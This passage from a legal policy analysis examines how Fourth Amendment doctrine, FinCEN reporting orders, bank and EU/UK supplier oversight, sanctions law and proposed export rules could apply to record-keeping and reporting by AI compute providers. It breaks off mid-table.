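Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act to let cloud companies report their customers, but the law would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to search a house, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Yet banks send the government millions of reports a year without a warrant, so the Fourth Amendment allows some compelled reporting by businesses.

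When officials demand customer records, courts consider the rights of the customer and the business separately. The customer may object that the records show how she lives or what her company is working on. The business may object that the records are its own papers, which it wants to keep from officials and competitors. Sometimes the business has a good claim even though the customer has none.

### Bank records

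Soon after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, a bankers' association, a bank, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to block it. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's recordkeeping and reporting rules by six votes to three. It found that making a bank keep copies of its customers' checks was not a seizure, because the government received nothing until it used a subpoena or other legal process. Banks did have to give the government reports of cash transactions above $10,000, but the Court thought this requirement reasonable because it covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency".

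The Court did not decide whether the cash reports violated depositors' rights, because no depositor in the case had claimed to make a transaction large enough to be reported. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Without them, the majority would have had only four votes.

*United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia had used subpoenas, which Miller argued were defective, to get his checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and so took the risk that they would pass it on. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. It made no difference that the Bank Secrecy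 Act had required the banks to keep copies. The privacy that bank customers now have against federal agencies comes mostly from a 1978 statute that Congress passed in response.

### Hotel registers and home-rental sites

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room and method of payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. Any police officer could ask to see them at any time, and a hotel operator who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before being penalized for refusing it.

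This protection is modest. An officer can write an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and the hotel can ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the officer fears that the hotel will alter the register in the meantime, he can guard it until the judge decides. The hotel owners did not challenge the duty to keep the register, and the Court left that duty in place. The case did not concern the guests' rights.

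A 2018 New York City law would have required home-rental platforms to send the city a monthly report on every short-term listing, including the host's name, address and contact details, the number of days rented and the money involved. The city wanted the data to find illegal rentals. Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway sued, and in *Airbnb v. City of New York* a federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, a month before it was due to take effect.

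The judge found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in their customer records, separate from any rights the hosts had. A company guards such data because competitors could use it and customers may leave if the company fails to protect it. The law required the platforms to hand over all of it every month, indefinitely, without suspicion about particular hosts and with no chance to object first. The city could not cite a decision upholding a demand for private business records on that scale. The ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020, and the platforms accepted narrower, quarterly reports.

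It is unclear how far the Airbnb reasoning extends. Employers report every worker's wages to the tax authorities, and few people think employers must be offered a hearing first. A court could cite this practice to uphold a requirement to report cloud customers in bulk. It could also strike the requirement down, reasoning that wage reports cover taxable payments, while most cloud customers have no duty to tell the government about their computing.

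### Location records

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) gave customers more protection. While investigating a series of store robberies, the FBI used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search and that the government generally needed a warrant. The Court did not overrule *Miller*, but it refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records gave a nearly complete picture of the man's movements and because people who carry a phone can hardly avoid producing them.

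The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to location records Google stored for its users. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only about two hours of his location data. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

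The Supreme Court majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they sit on Google's servers. Tern Labs could make the same claim about its code and training data on rented machines. But the majority also called location records "qualitatively different" from bank records, and it relied on how hard it is to live without a smartphone. A company that rents 4,000 chips has made a deliberate business purchase, and its name, payments and chip-hours look much more like the records Miller's banks held.

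That line may not last. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy points out that people in the 1970s could hardly do without banks or telephones either, so the Court's test fits poorly with the earlier decisions it did not overturn. CyberScoop reports that Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, treating the location history as Chatrie's personal property. That theory would probably protect Tern's stored files but not its provider's billing records. Justice Alito, in dissent, expected the decision to "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law.

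The measurements that providers take of their own machines fall between billing records and stored files. A log of traffic between chips contains none of Tern's code but can reveal that Tern is training a large model. The provider makes the log for its own purposes, which favors the government. But the Court held in 2001 that police searched a house when they measured its heat from the street, although they saw nothing inside. No decision settles whether the log is more like a business record or the heat measurement, though Tern has a weaker claim to privacy in a rented server than a person has in a home.

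Many of the customers that US rules target are foreigners abroad, who could not rely on these limits. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Lower courts have since allowed the government to collect the emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant. A company in Shanghai would therefore have little basis for objecting to a report about the servers it rents in Virginia. The provider could still object, because it has its own rights.

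### FinCEN's recent defeats

In March 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, to detect money laundering by drug cartels. It used a geographic targeting order, a temporary order that adds reporting duties in a chosen area. Businesses in Texas and California sued, and their cases led to different kinds of ruling.

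The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that FinCEN had probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The judge held that *Shultz* had allowed reports on abnormally large transactions, whereas a $200 threshold covered most of these shops' business. He also relied on *Morton Salt* (1950), where the Supreme Court let an agency require reports from companies but warned that a demand could be too sweeping and too unrelated to a proper inquiry.

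The Texas judge's ruling is more convincing on the businesses' rights, where it uses the reasoning of *Shultz* itself, than on the customers' rights. He declined to apply *Miller* because *Carpenter* had warned against extending old precedents to new situations. But he did not explain why changing $300 into pesos is more like having one's phone tracked than like depositing a check. A year later, *Chatrie* again treated bank records as unprotected.

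The California case, the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), shows how a low reporting threshold affects a small company. Novedades, a San Diego shop that cashes checks and sends money transfers, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. Under the order, it would have had to report at least 99% of its transactions, and its owner estimated that the forms would take at least 14 hours a day. In the one week the order was in force, she lost more than half of the customers she explained it to, and a competitor five minutes away was outside the covered area.

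In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction without ruling on the Fourth Amendment question. The statute lets FinCEN act by "order", and the court held that an order must concern particular businesses and the facts about them. A duty on every money services business in an area is a rule, so FinCEN should have invited public comment. FinCEN had also probably failed to consider what compliance would cost. For contrast, the court cited a 1991 order against a single money transmitter, issued after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing there.

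FinCEN has continued with a higher threshold and a smaller area that no longer includes California or Arizona. Its latest order covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico and runs until March 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, heard FinCEN's appeal in November 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) described the judges as inclined to keep blocking the original order. They had not ruled by early September 2026, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents businesses in these cases. Their decision could be the first from an appeals court on whether the Fourth Amendment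 limits how low the cash threshold can go.

The targeting power could apply to compute providers because the statute also covers any "nonfinancial trade or business". FinCEN has used it on businesses in the Los Angeles Fashion District and on electronics exporters near Miami. Based on the statute's wording alone, FinCEN could order cloud companies in Santa Clara, California, to report every payment above $1 million for 180 days, without first classifying them as financial institutions. It would have to tie the order to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Stored Communications Act might still forbid the reports. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, it would also have to either single out particular companies and give facts about them or go through rulemaking. The reports would show who paid, but little about what the customers were training.

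FinCEN also lost a case over a nationwide rule that required reports on home purchases made by companies and trusts without a mortgage, a common way to hide money. A federal judge in eastern Texas struck down the rule on March 19, 2026, in *Flowers Title Companies v. Bessent*. The Bank Secrecy Act lets FinCEN require reports of suspicious transactions, but the judge found that FinCEN had not explained why a whole category of purchases was suspicious, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. FinCEN appealed in May and says nobody currently has to file. A judge in Florida had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*.

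If Treasury applied the Act to compute, the *Flowers* reasoning would make it hard to treat every large rental by a foreign company as suspicious. Congress could avoid that problem by writing the reporting duty into a statute. The procedural arguments that won in California would help little against BIS, since export control law exempts it from the usual rulemaking requirements. A cloud company fighting a BIS reporting rule would have to argue that the rule exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

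### Three designs for compute records

The table shows how the Fourth Amendment claims of an American customer and an American provider would probably fare if Congress required bank-style records from compute providers and amended the privacy statutes to permit them.

| Design | Customer's claim | Provider's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps records, and officials request particular ones | Weak for billing records, strong for code and data | Weak, if it can object before a penalty |
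| Routine reports above a high compute threshold | Probably weak, if limited to identity and quantity | Probably weak |
| Monthly reports on all customers | Unsettled, probably weak for billing records | Strong, though on thin authority |

The legally safest design would require providers to keep records but not report them. Under *Shultz*, a duty to keep records is not a seizure, and the hotel case left such a duty in place. Officials who wanted Tern's file could subpoena its provider, which could challenge the subpoena. Lawmakers would mainly have to avoid the mistake Los Angeles made. A law that fined a provider for failing to hand over a file on the spot would be vulnerable, but it would probably survive if it gave the provider two weeks to go to a judge first. Requiring providers to keep customers' code too would help officials little, since they would still need a warrant to read it.

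Routine reports above a high threshold most closely resemble the cash reports in *Shultz*. A training run of 10^26 operations is abnormally large, costing about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to cross the thresholds in its September 2024 proposal. The dollar figure from the banking cases is a poor guide to a compute threshold because, even adjusted for inflation since 1972, it would rent only about 50 chips for a month, and many ordinary companies rent that many. A court would more likely ask what share of a provider's customers the rule covers.

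No court has decided how low a reporting threshold can go. The Supreme Court accepted $10,000 in 1974, and a trial judge rejected $200 in 2025. Inflation has made the fixed threshold for cash reports cover more ordinary business over time, and cheaper chips would have the same effect on a fixed compute threshold. A rule that was reasonable when it covered 15 companies might be harder to defend once it covered 5,000, so a law that required regular updates to the threshold would be easier to defend.

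The legal limits also depend on what the reports contain. Commerce's 2024 proposal on cloud customers covered how a customer protected its trained model from theft. The customer might reasonably regard that as private business information, not something it had shared by renting machines. *Miller* would not apply to a developer that had to report on its own training, because the developer would be giving up its own papers. The developer would have to argue, under *Morton Salt*, that the demand was too sweeping or had too little to do with the agency's lawful purpose.

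Monthly reports on all customers would closely resemble the law that the New York judge blocked. A provider could argue that the government was taking its entire customer list, including students renting five-dollar servers, without suspecting any of them. The government could reply that it needs the full list to find developers who split their training among providers. That is a better reason than New York had, but it would justify reports on sizable rentals more easily than reports on every rental.

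Customers would have more trouble challenging bulk reports. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected a scooter rider's claim against Los Angeles, which required rental companies to send it location data for every trip. The court reasoned that riders knowingly share their location with the company. *Chatrie* protected location data that people had shared with Google, which casts doubt on that decision. It casts less doubt on requiring reports that contain only a name, an amount and a number of chips.

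### Could cloud computing be a closely regulated industry?

In closely regulated industries, owners have so little reason to expect privacy that inspectors may enter and examine records without a warrant and without giving the owner a chance to object first. The Supreme Court has recognized four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including trucking and pharmacies. Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that hotels belonged on the list, but the Court disagreed. It reasoned that most businesses, like hotels, had to follow many rules on matters such as licenses, taxes and cleanliness, and that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

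Cloud computing looks more like hotels than mines. It has no general licensing system or specialized supervisor, and for most of the industry's history BIS told companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. As with hotels, where guests sometimes deal drugs or traffic people, the danger comes from a few customers, whereas a gun shop sells the dangerous thing itself. The remote access rule of November 2026 adds some regulation of chips, but it has been in force for less than a month and mainly concerns data centers abroad.

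An industry can qualify as closely regulated without a long history of regulation. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court noted that requiring such a history would exclude new and hazardous industries such as nuclear power. Supporters of AI regulation could make the same argument if Congress created a licensing system for the most powerful clusters. They would have a better chance with a narrow category, such as operators of more than 100,000 advanced chips, than with cloud computing as a whole, because a company that hosts small websites has little in common with one that can train a leading model.

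Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections without a warrant must meet three conditions. The government needs a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit when, where and how inspectors act. National security would probably satisfy the first condition, and Congress could write the limits. It would be harder to show that inspecting records without a warrant is necessary, because providers can't easily falsify usage logs that they also need for billing. A subpoena with advance notice should therefore usually produce the same information as a surprise visit.

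The argument for unannounced inspections is stronger for the chips themselves. An inspector can't rely on the owner's ledger to confirm that a building holds 10,000 chips, and the owner could move chips in before an announced visit. A law allowing a fixed number of unannounced counts each year at the largest sites might therefore pass all three conditions, if a court accepted that the industry was closely regulated. The government would not learn from these counts who was renting the chips.

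## How financial supervisors reach banks, payment systems and their cloud suppliers

If the restaurant owner's bank overlooks her three deposits of $9,500, it files no report. The government may still find out, because federal examiners visit the bank regularly and compare a sample of accounts with the reports the bank filed. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal would have let officials audit a provider, but it didn't include regular visits.

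### What supervision adds to reports

Bank supervision begins before a bank opens. A company that wants to take insured deposits needs approval for deposit insurance and a charter from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator. Officials review the proposed owners and managers and can reject the application.

After that, a federal or state agency examines the bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and in good condition. Examiners check its loans, its computer systems and its anti-money-laundering program. Under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the federal agency must issue a cease-and-desist order if the bank has no adequate program or hasn't fixed a problem that examiners already reported. The same section lets the agency fine the bank, remove a manager for serious misconduct, and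 ban that person from the industry.

These orders can harm a bank more than a fine. In October 2024, alongside FinCEN's penalty, the OCC capped the combined assets of TD Bank's two US banks at their existing level of about $434 billion.

Cloud companies need no federal charter to open for business, and no US agency licenses them as such, examines them on a schedule or can remove their managers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue those that mislead customers about their security, BIS can inspect exporters' records, and a federal program reviews cloud services that government agencies want to buy.

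### Payment systems under Title VIII

Congress extended bank-style supervision to some payment systems in Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a "financial market utility" for this supervision. These utilities are systems through which financial institutions transfer, clear or settle payments or securities. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. In July 2012 the Council designated eight, including CHIPS, which settles large dollar payments between banks, and the main American clearing houses for stocks and options.

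The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission examines each designated system at least once a year. The agency can use most of its section 8 powers, including issuing orders and removing managers, as if the system were an insured bank. Title VIII doesn't itself require a license, though other laws often do.

A designated system must also give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks. The Options Clearing Corporation filed such a notice in 2021 before moving its core clearing software to a cloud provider. If another company performs a service integral to a designated system, the supervisor can examine that service too.

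In 2019 two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Council to consider designating the leading cloud companies. The definition fits them poorly, because cloud companies run the computers on which others settle payments but don't operate the settlement systems. Title I of the same law also lets the Council subject non-bank financial companies to Federal Reserve supervision, but only if at least 85% of their revenue or assets comes from financial activities, and Amazon and Microsoft are far below that threshold.

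### Bank examiners and cloud suppliers

American regulators reach cloud companies through the banks that hire them. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962, codified in the U.S. Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies*, lets a regulator examine a service that a bank buys "to the same extent as if" the bank performed it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days after the contract is made or the service starts, whichever comes first.

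This power matters more as banks move their systems to the cloud. In a report on cloud services, the US Treasury found that some small and mid-sized financial institutions run entirely in the cloud. ABA Banking Journal (2023) cited the Bank Service Company Act in its summary of the report and noted that the report imposed no new requirements.

Examiners have applied the Act to cloud companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019. A 2021 rule requires suppliers themselves to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more.

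The Act still gives regulators much less power over suppliers than they have over banks. It covers bookkeeping, accounting and "similar functions", which clearly includes running a bank's ledger but may not include everything a cloud company sells. It also covers only the service, so an examiner can ask how the provider backs up the bank's ledger but has no basis for asking who rents the provider's AI chips. If something is wrong, the regulator's main remedy is to order the bank to fix it or change suppliers. The regulator can use section 8 against an independent supplier only in narrow cases, such as reckless participation in a violation that harms the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* lists the proper extent of this authority as a question Congress may want to consider.

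### Nineteen critical suppliers in the European Union

The European Union supervises some of the suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, the European banking, insurance and securities authorities jointly designate technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. One of these authorities leads the oversight of each designated supplier.

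DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. The authorities combined these registers to see which suppliers the sector depended on and decide which were critical, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Tern Labs' rental would not appear in the registers, because customers keep them and Tern isn't a financial firm.

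The authorities announced their first list on November 18, 2025. PwC Legal names most of the providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, and the data-center companies Equinix and InterXion. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* adds Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. The list still had 19 providers in September 2026, according to ECO's *T-Systems reforça a sua posição como fornecedor de tecnologia* (2026).

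Equinix and InterXion are on the list, which shows that the companies a law should cover depend on its purpose. They rent out data-center space and would be poor sources of customer records, but a bank's systems stop if the building that houses them loses power. CoreWeave, an American company that specializes in renting out AI chips, is not on the list, although it would be an obvious candidate for any law about AI compute.

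Under the European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), the authority in charge can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to security, contract terms and subcontracting. If a supplier withholds documents or blocks an inspection, the authority must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A supplier that refused for the whole period would pay at most:

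1% × (annual turnover ÷ 365) × 182 days ≈ 0.5% of annual turnover

For a company with €100 billion in turnover, that is about €500 million.

The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal, according to the European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), and the authority publishes the supplier's name if the explanation is inadequate. Even in Europe, the strongest sanction acts through the supplier's customers. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks and other financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts.

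None of this requires a supplier to identify who rents its chips. The regulation's four criteria for designation all concern financial firms' dependence on the supplier (European Union, 2022). The regulation even protects other customers' privacy to some extent. Contracts for important services must give a bank and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier, but the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

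Regulators mostly receive information about breakdowns. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about a third of which had effects across borders, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. AI matters here as a possible cause of such incidents. The European Commission will review the designation criteria in 2027, and ESMA plans to take account of AI models that are highly capable of cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*.

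### Britain's critical third parties

Britain designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first "critical third parties" from July 13, 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The designations cover the same Irish and Luxembourg subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the EU list. In January, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

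The Treasury chooses which suppliers to cover, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them jointly. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Section 18* (2023), the test is whether a failure of a supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it.

British regulators can go further than their EU counterparts because they can write binding rules for these suppliers and order a supplier to do, or stop doing, "anything specified in the direction". A supplier that follows an order meant to protect financial stability is not liable for damages if it acts in good faith. Regulators can also demand information, appoint investigators, and get a warrant to enter premises.

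The section gives regulators no power to fine a supplier. They can criticize it publicly, restrict its services to financial firms, or ban them. Before banning a supplier's services, they must be satisfied that the ban won't threaten financial stability. That will be hard to show for a supplier that the Treasury designated because losing its services could be dangerous.

The power to give orders is worded broadly. Rules for suppliers must concern their services to financial firms, but the clause on orders doesn't repeat that limit. It requires only that the order advance one of the regulator's objectives, and the FCA's include keeping financial crime out of the financial system. On a literal reading, the FCA might be able to order Amazon to look into a cloud customer it suspected of defrauding banks. It would find it much harder to justify asking who was training a large AI model. The FCA's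 *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the oversight as limited to the resilience of services to British financial firms, and adds that designation isn't the same as authorization, the license that banks need.

The table compares the powers over each kind of business. It leaves out laws that apply to companies in general.

| Business | License | Routine examination | Binding orders | Removal of managers |
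|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Yes | Every 12 to 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| Payment system designated under Title VIII | Not under Title VIII | At least yearly | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud supplier to a US bank | No | Possible, for services to the bank | Mostly to the bank | Only in narrow cases |
| Critical supplier under DORA | No | Yes | Recommendations; orders go to financial firms | No |
| British critical third party | No | Yes | Yes | No |

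### Europe's list of obliged entities and its AI Act

The closest European equivalent to the Bank Secrecy Act's list of covered businesses is the list of "obliged entities" in the anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024. Most of the regulation applies from July 10, 2027. The directive on enforcement uses the same list (European Union, 2024). Article 3 of the regulation names banks and other financial institutions, including crypto companies, as well as accountants, lawyers for some of their work, estate agents, casinos, dealers in jewels and expensive cars, art dealers and, from 2029, professional football clubs. It doesn't cover cloud companies or anyone else for renting out computing power.

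Member states can add businesses if their national risk assessment finds that a sector is exposed to money laundering or terrorist financing. A government that wanted to add compute providers would need a reason related to illicit finance, as the US Treasury would. An operator that accepted cryptocurrency from anonymous customers might qualify.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates those who develop AI systems or models, use the systems professionally, import or distribute them, or build them into products. A firm that only supplies chips or computing power does none of these things, but one clause might affect it indirectly. A company that supplies tools or services for a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with the developer about the technical information and help it will provide. Renting out chips might count as such a service,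 but the information would go to the developer and not to a regulator.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Tern's sixty-day run used about 7 × 10^24 operations, so it would pass that threshold after about 85 days on the same chips. If Tern trained the model for that long and planned to sell it in Europe, Tern would have to notify the Commission, but the companies that supplied the chips would not.

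Cloud companies in Europe have a general cybersecurity regulator. Under a 2022 directive known as NIS2, national authorities can inspect large cloud and data-center companies, give them binding instructions and fine them up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other measures fail, they can ask a court to suspend a chief executive temporarily. NIS2 also requires companies that register domain names to verify their customers' data, but this rule doesn't cover cloud companies. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered cloud companies and excluded registrars.

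### Sanctions law

US sanctions apply to every industry, including banking and cloud computing. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks a company, everyone under US jurisdiction must stop dealing with it. The block also covers any company at least 50% owned by blocked persons, even if OFAC hasn't named it. A bank freezes a blocked company's deposits, while a cloud provider closes its account and freezes any prepaid balance. Some sanctions programs cover whole countries, so a provider has to know whether a customer is connecting from Iran or North Korea.

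Sanctions law includes two of the bank-style duties, reporting and record-keeping. Anyone who freezes property, or refuses a transaction because sanctions forbid it, must report that to OFAC within ten business days. Since March 2025, everyone has had to keep records of transactions subject to sanctions rules for ten years, twice as long as the Bank Secrecy Act requires of banks. A cloud provider's report would name a customer, so it could raise the same conflict with the Stored Communications Act as the 2024 proposal.

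OFAC doesn't generally prescribe identity checks, but it can penalize a company that didn't know its customer was blocked. Microsoft paid almost $3 million in 2023 to settle such a case. It had sold software and services through partners that didn't always tell it who the final customers were, and some of those customers were blocked Russian companies or were in Crimea. Its screening also missed names written in Cyrillic. A provider that sells AI compute through resellers runs the same risk, so it has a reason to ask who their customers are even though no KYC rule requires it.

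Sanctions cover only the people and places that the government has named. A company in Shanghai that isn't on the list, and has no blocked owners, can rent 4,000 chips in Virginia without violating sanctions. Bank examiners routinely review how a bank screens for blocked customers, but no agency does that at cloud companies, so OFAC has to rely on tips, its own investigations and companies that report their own violations, as Microsoft did.

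## Which kinds of provider each definition covers

Sanctions law applies to every business under US jurisdiction. The measures written for AI compute each apply only to businesses that fit its definition, so one measure can cover a company that another does not.

The table shows which of eight kinds of provider each of four definitions covers. The definitions come from the January 2024 proposal on cloud customers, the September 2024 proposal on reporting by developers and cluster owners, section 744.24 of the export rules, and the two versions of the Remote Access Security Act. Only section 744.24 is in force. The table assumes that the provider is American unless otherwise noted, and that its customers are the ones each measure targets. For section 744.24, it also assumes that the chips are abroad and that the customer gets more than 12 million TPP. For the bills, "yes" means that BIS could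 require a license.

| Provider | Cloud customer proposal | Reporting proposal | Section 744.24 | House bill / Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large IaaS cloud | Yes | Only for its own large clusters and models | Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Specialized GPU cloud | Yes | Only for its own large clusters and models | Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Marketplace for chip owners and renters | Yes if it resells; otherwise disputed | No | Disputed | Yes / Yes |
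| Data-center landlord | No | Probably not | Probably not | No / No |
| German subsidiary of a US cloud | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Host of open-weight models | Depends on what customers can run | Only for its own large clusters and models | Disputed | Probably / Depends on what customers can run |
| Developer selling access to its own model | Depends on what customers can run | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Disputed | Probably / Probably not |
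| Company using its own chips | No | Yes, above the thresholds | Only if it trains or supplies models for a restricted company | Only if it is foreign and works from elsewhere / No |

None of the eight falls under the Bank Secrecy Act for supplying computing power. The state laws on frontier models cover only businesses that train them.

The first two rows are identical because none of the definitions depends on how much of a cloud company's business is AI. The burden would still differ a lot. Under the 2024 proposal, most of the foreign accounts a general cloud company checked would have nothing to do with AI, while nearly all of those a GPU cloud checked would be used for AI.

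### Landlords, marketplaces and subsidiaries

Commerce's examples in the January 2024 proposal left out the owner of a building where someone else trains a model. Section 744.24 is less clear, because after a change of use BIS puts the license duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center" or another party making the transfer. A landlord in Warsaw owns the data center if "data center" means the building. But the reference to another party "making the transfer" implies that the owner must be making one too, and a landlord that supplies space and power transfers nothing when its tenant signs up a company from Shanghai. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which normally means the tenant.

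Landlords can still break export law. Greenberg Traurig, in an advisory on Mondaq (2026) that predates the November rule, warns that operators who only host their tenants' servers can no longer assume that export controls don't concern them. The controls apply to the chips wherever they go, and even a non-American company breaks them if it proceeds with a transaction it knows involves a violation. The export regulations also forbid anyone to store or service an item they know was exported illegally. A landlord that learned its tenant's servers were smuggled could therefore be liable for keeping them running.

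Marketplaces are harder to classify because they work in different ways. A marketplace that buys capacity and sells it under its own name is a reseller, and Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the 2024 proposal would have bound resellers as well as providers. A marketplace that only lists offers and takes a commission has a good argument that each chip owner is the provider. But the definition has no minimum size, so under that reading a graphic designer in Ohio who rents out four graphics cards at night would need a written customer identification program.

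Many marketplaces fall between the two, because they take the payment and start the customer's job on the owner's machine without buying the capacity first. The marketplace has the customer's name and card number, while the designer sees only a job. Treating the marketplace as the provider puts the duty on the company that holds the records, and it fits Commerce's broad commentary better than treating the designer as the provider does.

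Section 744.24 covers access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review summary, so a Shanghai company that rents through a marketplace is still a restricted customer. It's less clear who needs the license. The marketplace doesn't possess any chips, but it decides who uses them, and a change of use counts as a transfer. The threshold is also hard to apply to 800 H100s that belong to a hundred owners. BIS adds up chips across separate sites only if they work as a single pooled resource, according to Holland & Knight. The chips probably don't meet that test if they run unrelated jobs, but they might if the marketplace's software spread one customer's work across all of them. The owners would at least have a defense, since few would know who the customer was.

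Lawyers also disagree about the German subsidiary. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) quotes the proposed definition of a provider as any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) describes the proposal as also covering companies that a US person owns, which would include the subsidiary. That reading is probably wrong, because Commerce agreed in its commentary that covering subsidiaries abroad would go beyond Trump's order. Section 744.24, by contrast, covers the subsidiary. WilmerHale notes that the section has no exception for data centers operated by US-headquartered companies, so the subsidiary needs a license on the same terms as a Polish competitor.

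The House bill's definition may cover even a company that uses its own chips and has no customers to identify. It includes any foreign person who uses a chip under US jurisdiction over a network from another location. Read literally, that includes a London company whose engineers log in to servers the company owns in Virginia. BIS would still have to find a serious risk before it could act.

The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires chip recipients to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. This duty comes with the license, so it applies regardless of the recipient's business model, to a factory as well as a cloud company.

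### Model hosts and software that is "not predefined"

The 2024 proposal counted a service as IaaS only if customers could "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Tern Labs' online translation service doesn't meet that condition, because its customers type text into a program that Tern chose. The software trade group BSA told Commerce that the definition appeared to exclude software and platform services, including "serverless" ones, where the customer never manages a machine. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* also describes the definition as fairly narrow, but notes that Commerce used broader language elsewhere in the proposal.

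BSA's reading goes too far for some serverless products. Some serverless products let a customer call a ready-made model, while others run a program the customer wrote and uploaded. In the second case, the provider chooses the platform, but the customer's program is not predefined. Morrison Foerster similarly concluded in 2024 that platform services could fall within the definition if customers can run their own software on them.

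The Senate's Remote Access Security Act uses the definition of IaaS from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST has a separate category, Platform as a Service, for services that run a customer's own applications but don't let the customer control the operating system. So a product of that kind can be IaaS under the 2024 proposal but not under the Senate bill.

| What the customer of a model host can do | January 2024 proposal | Senate bill |
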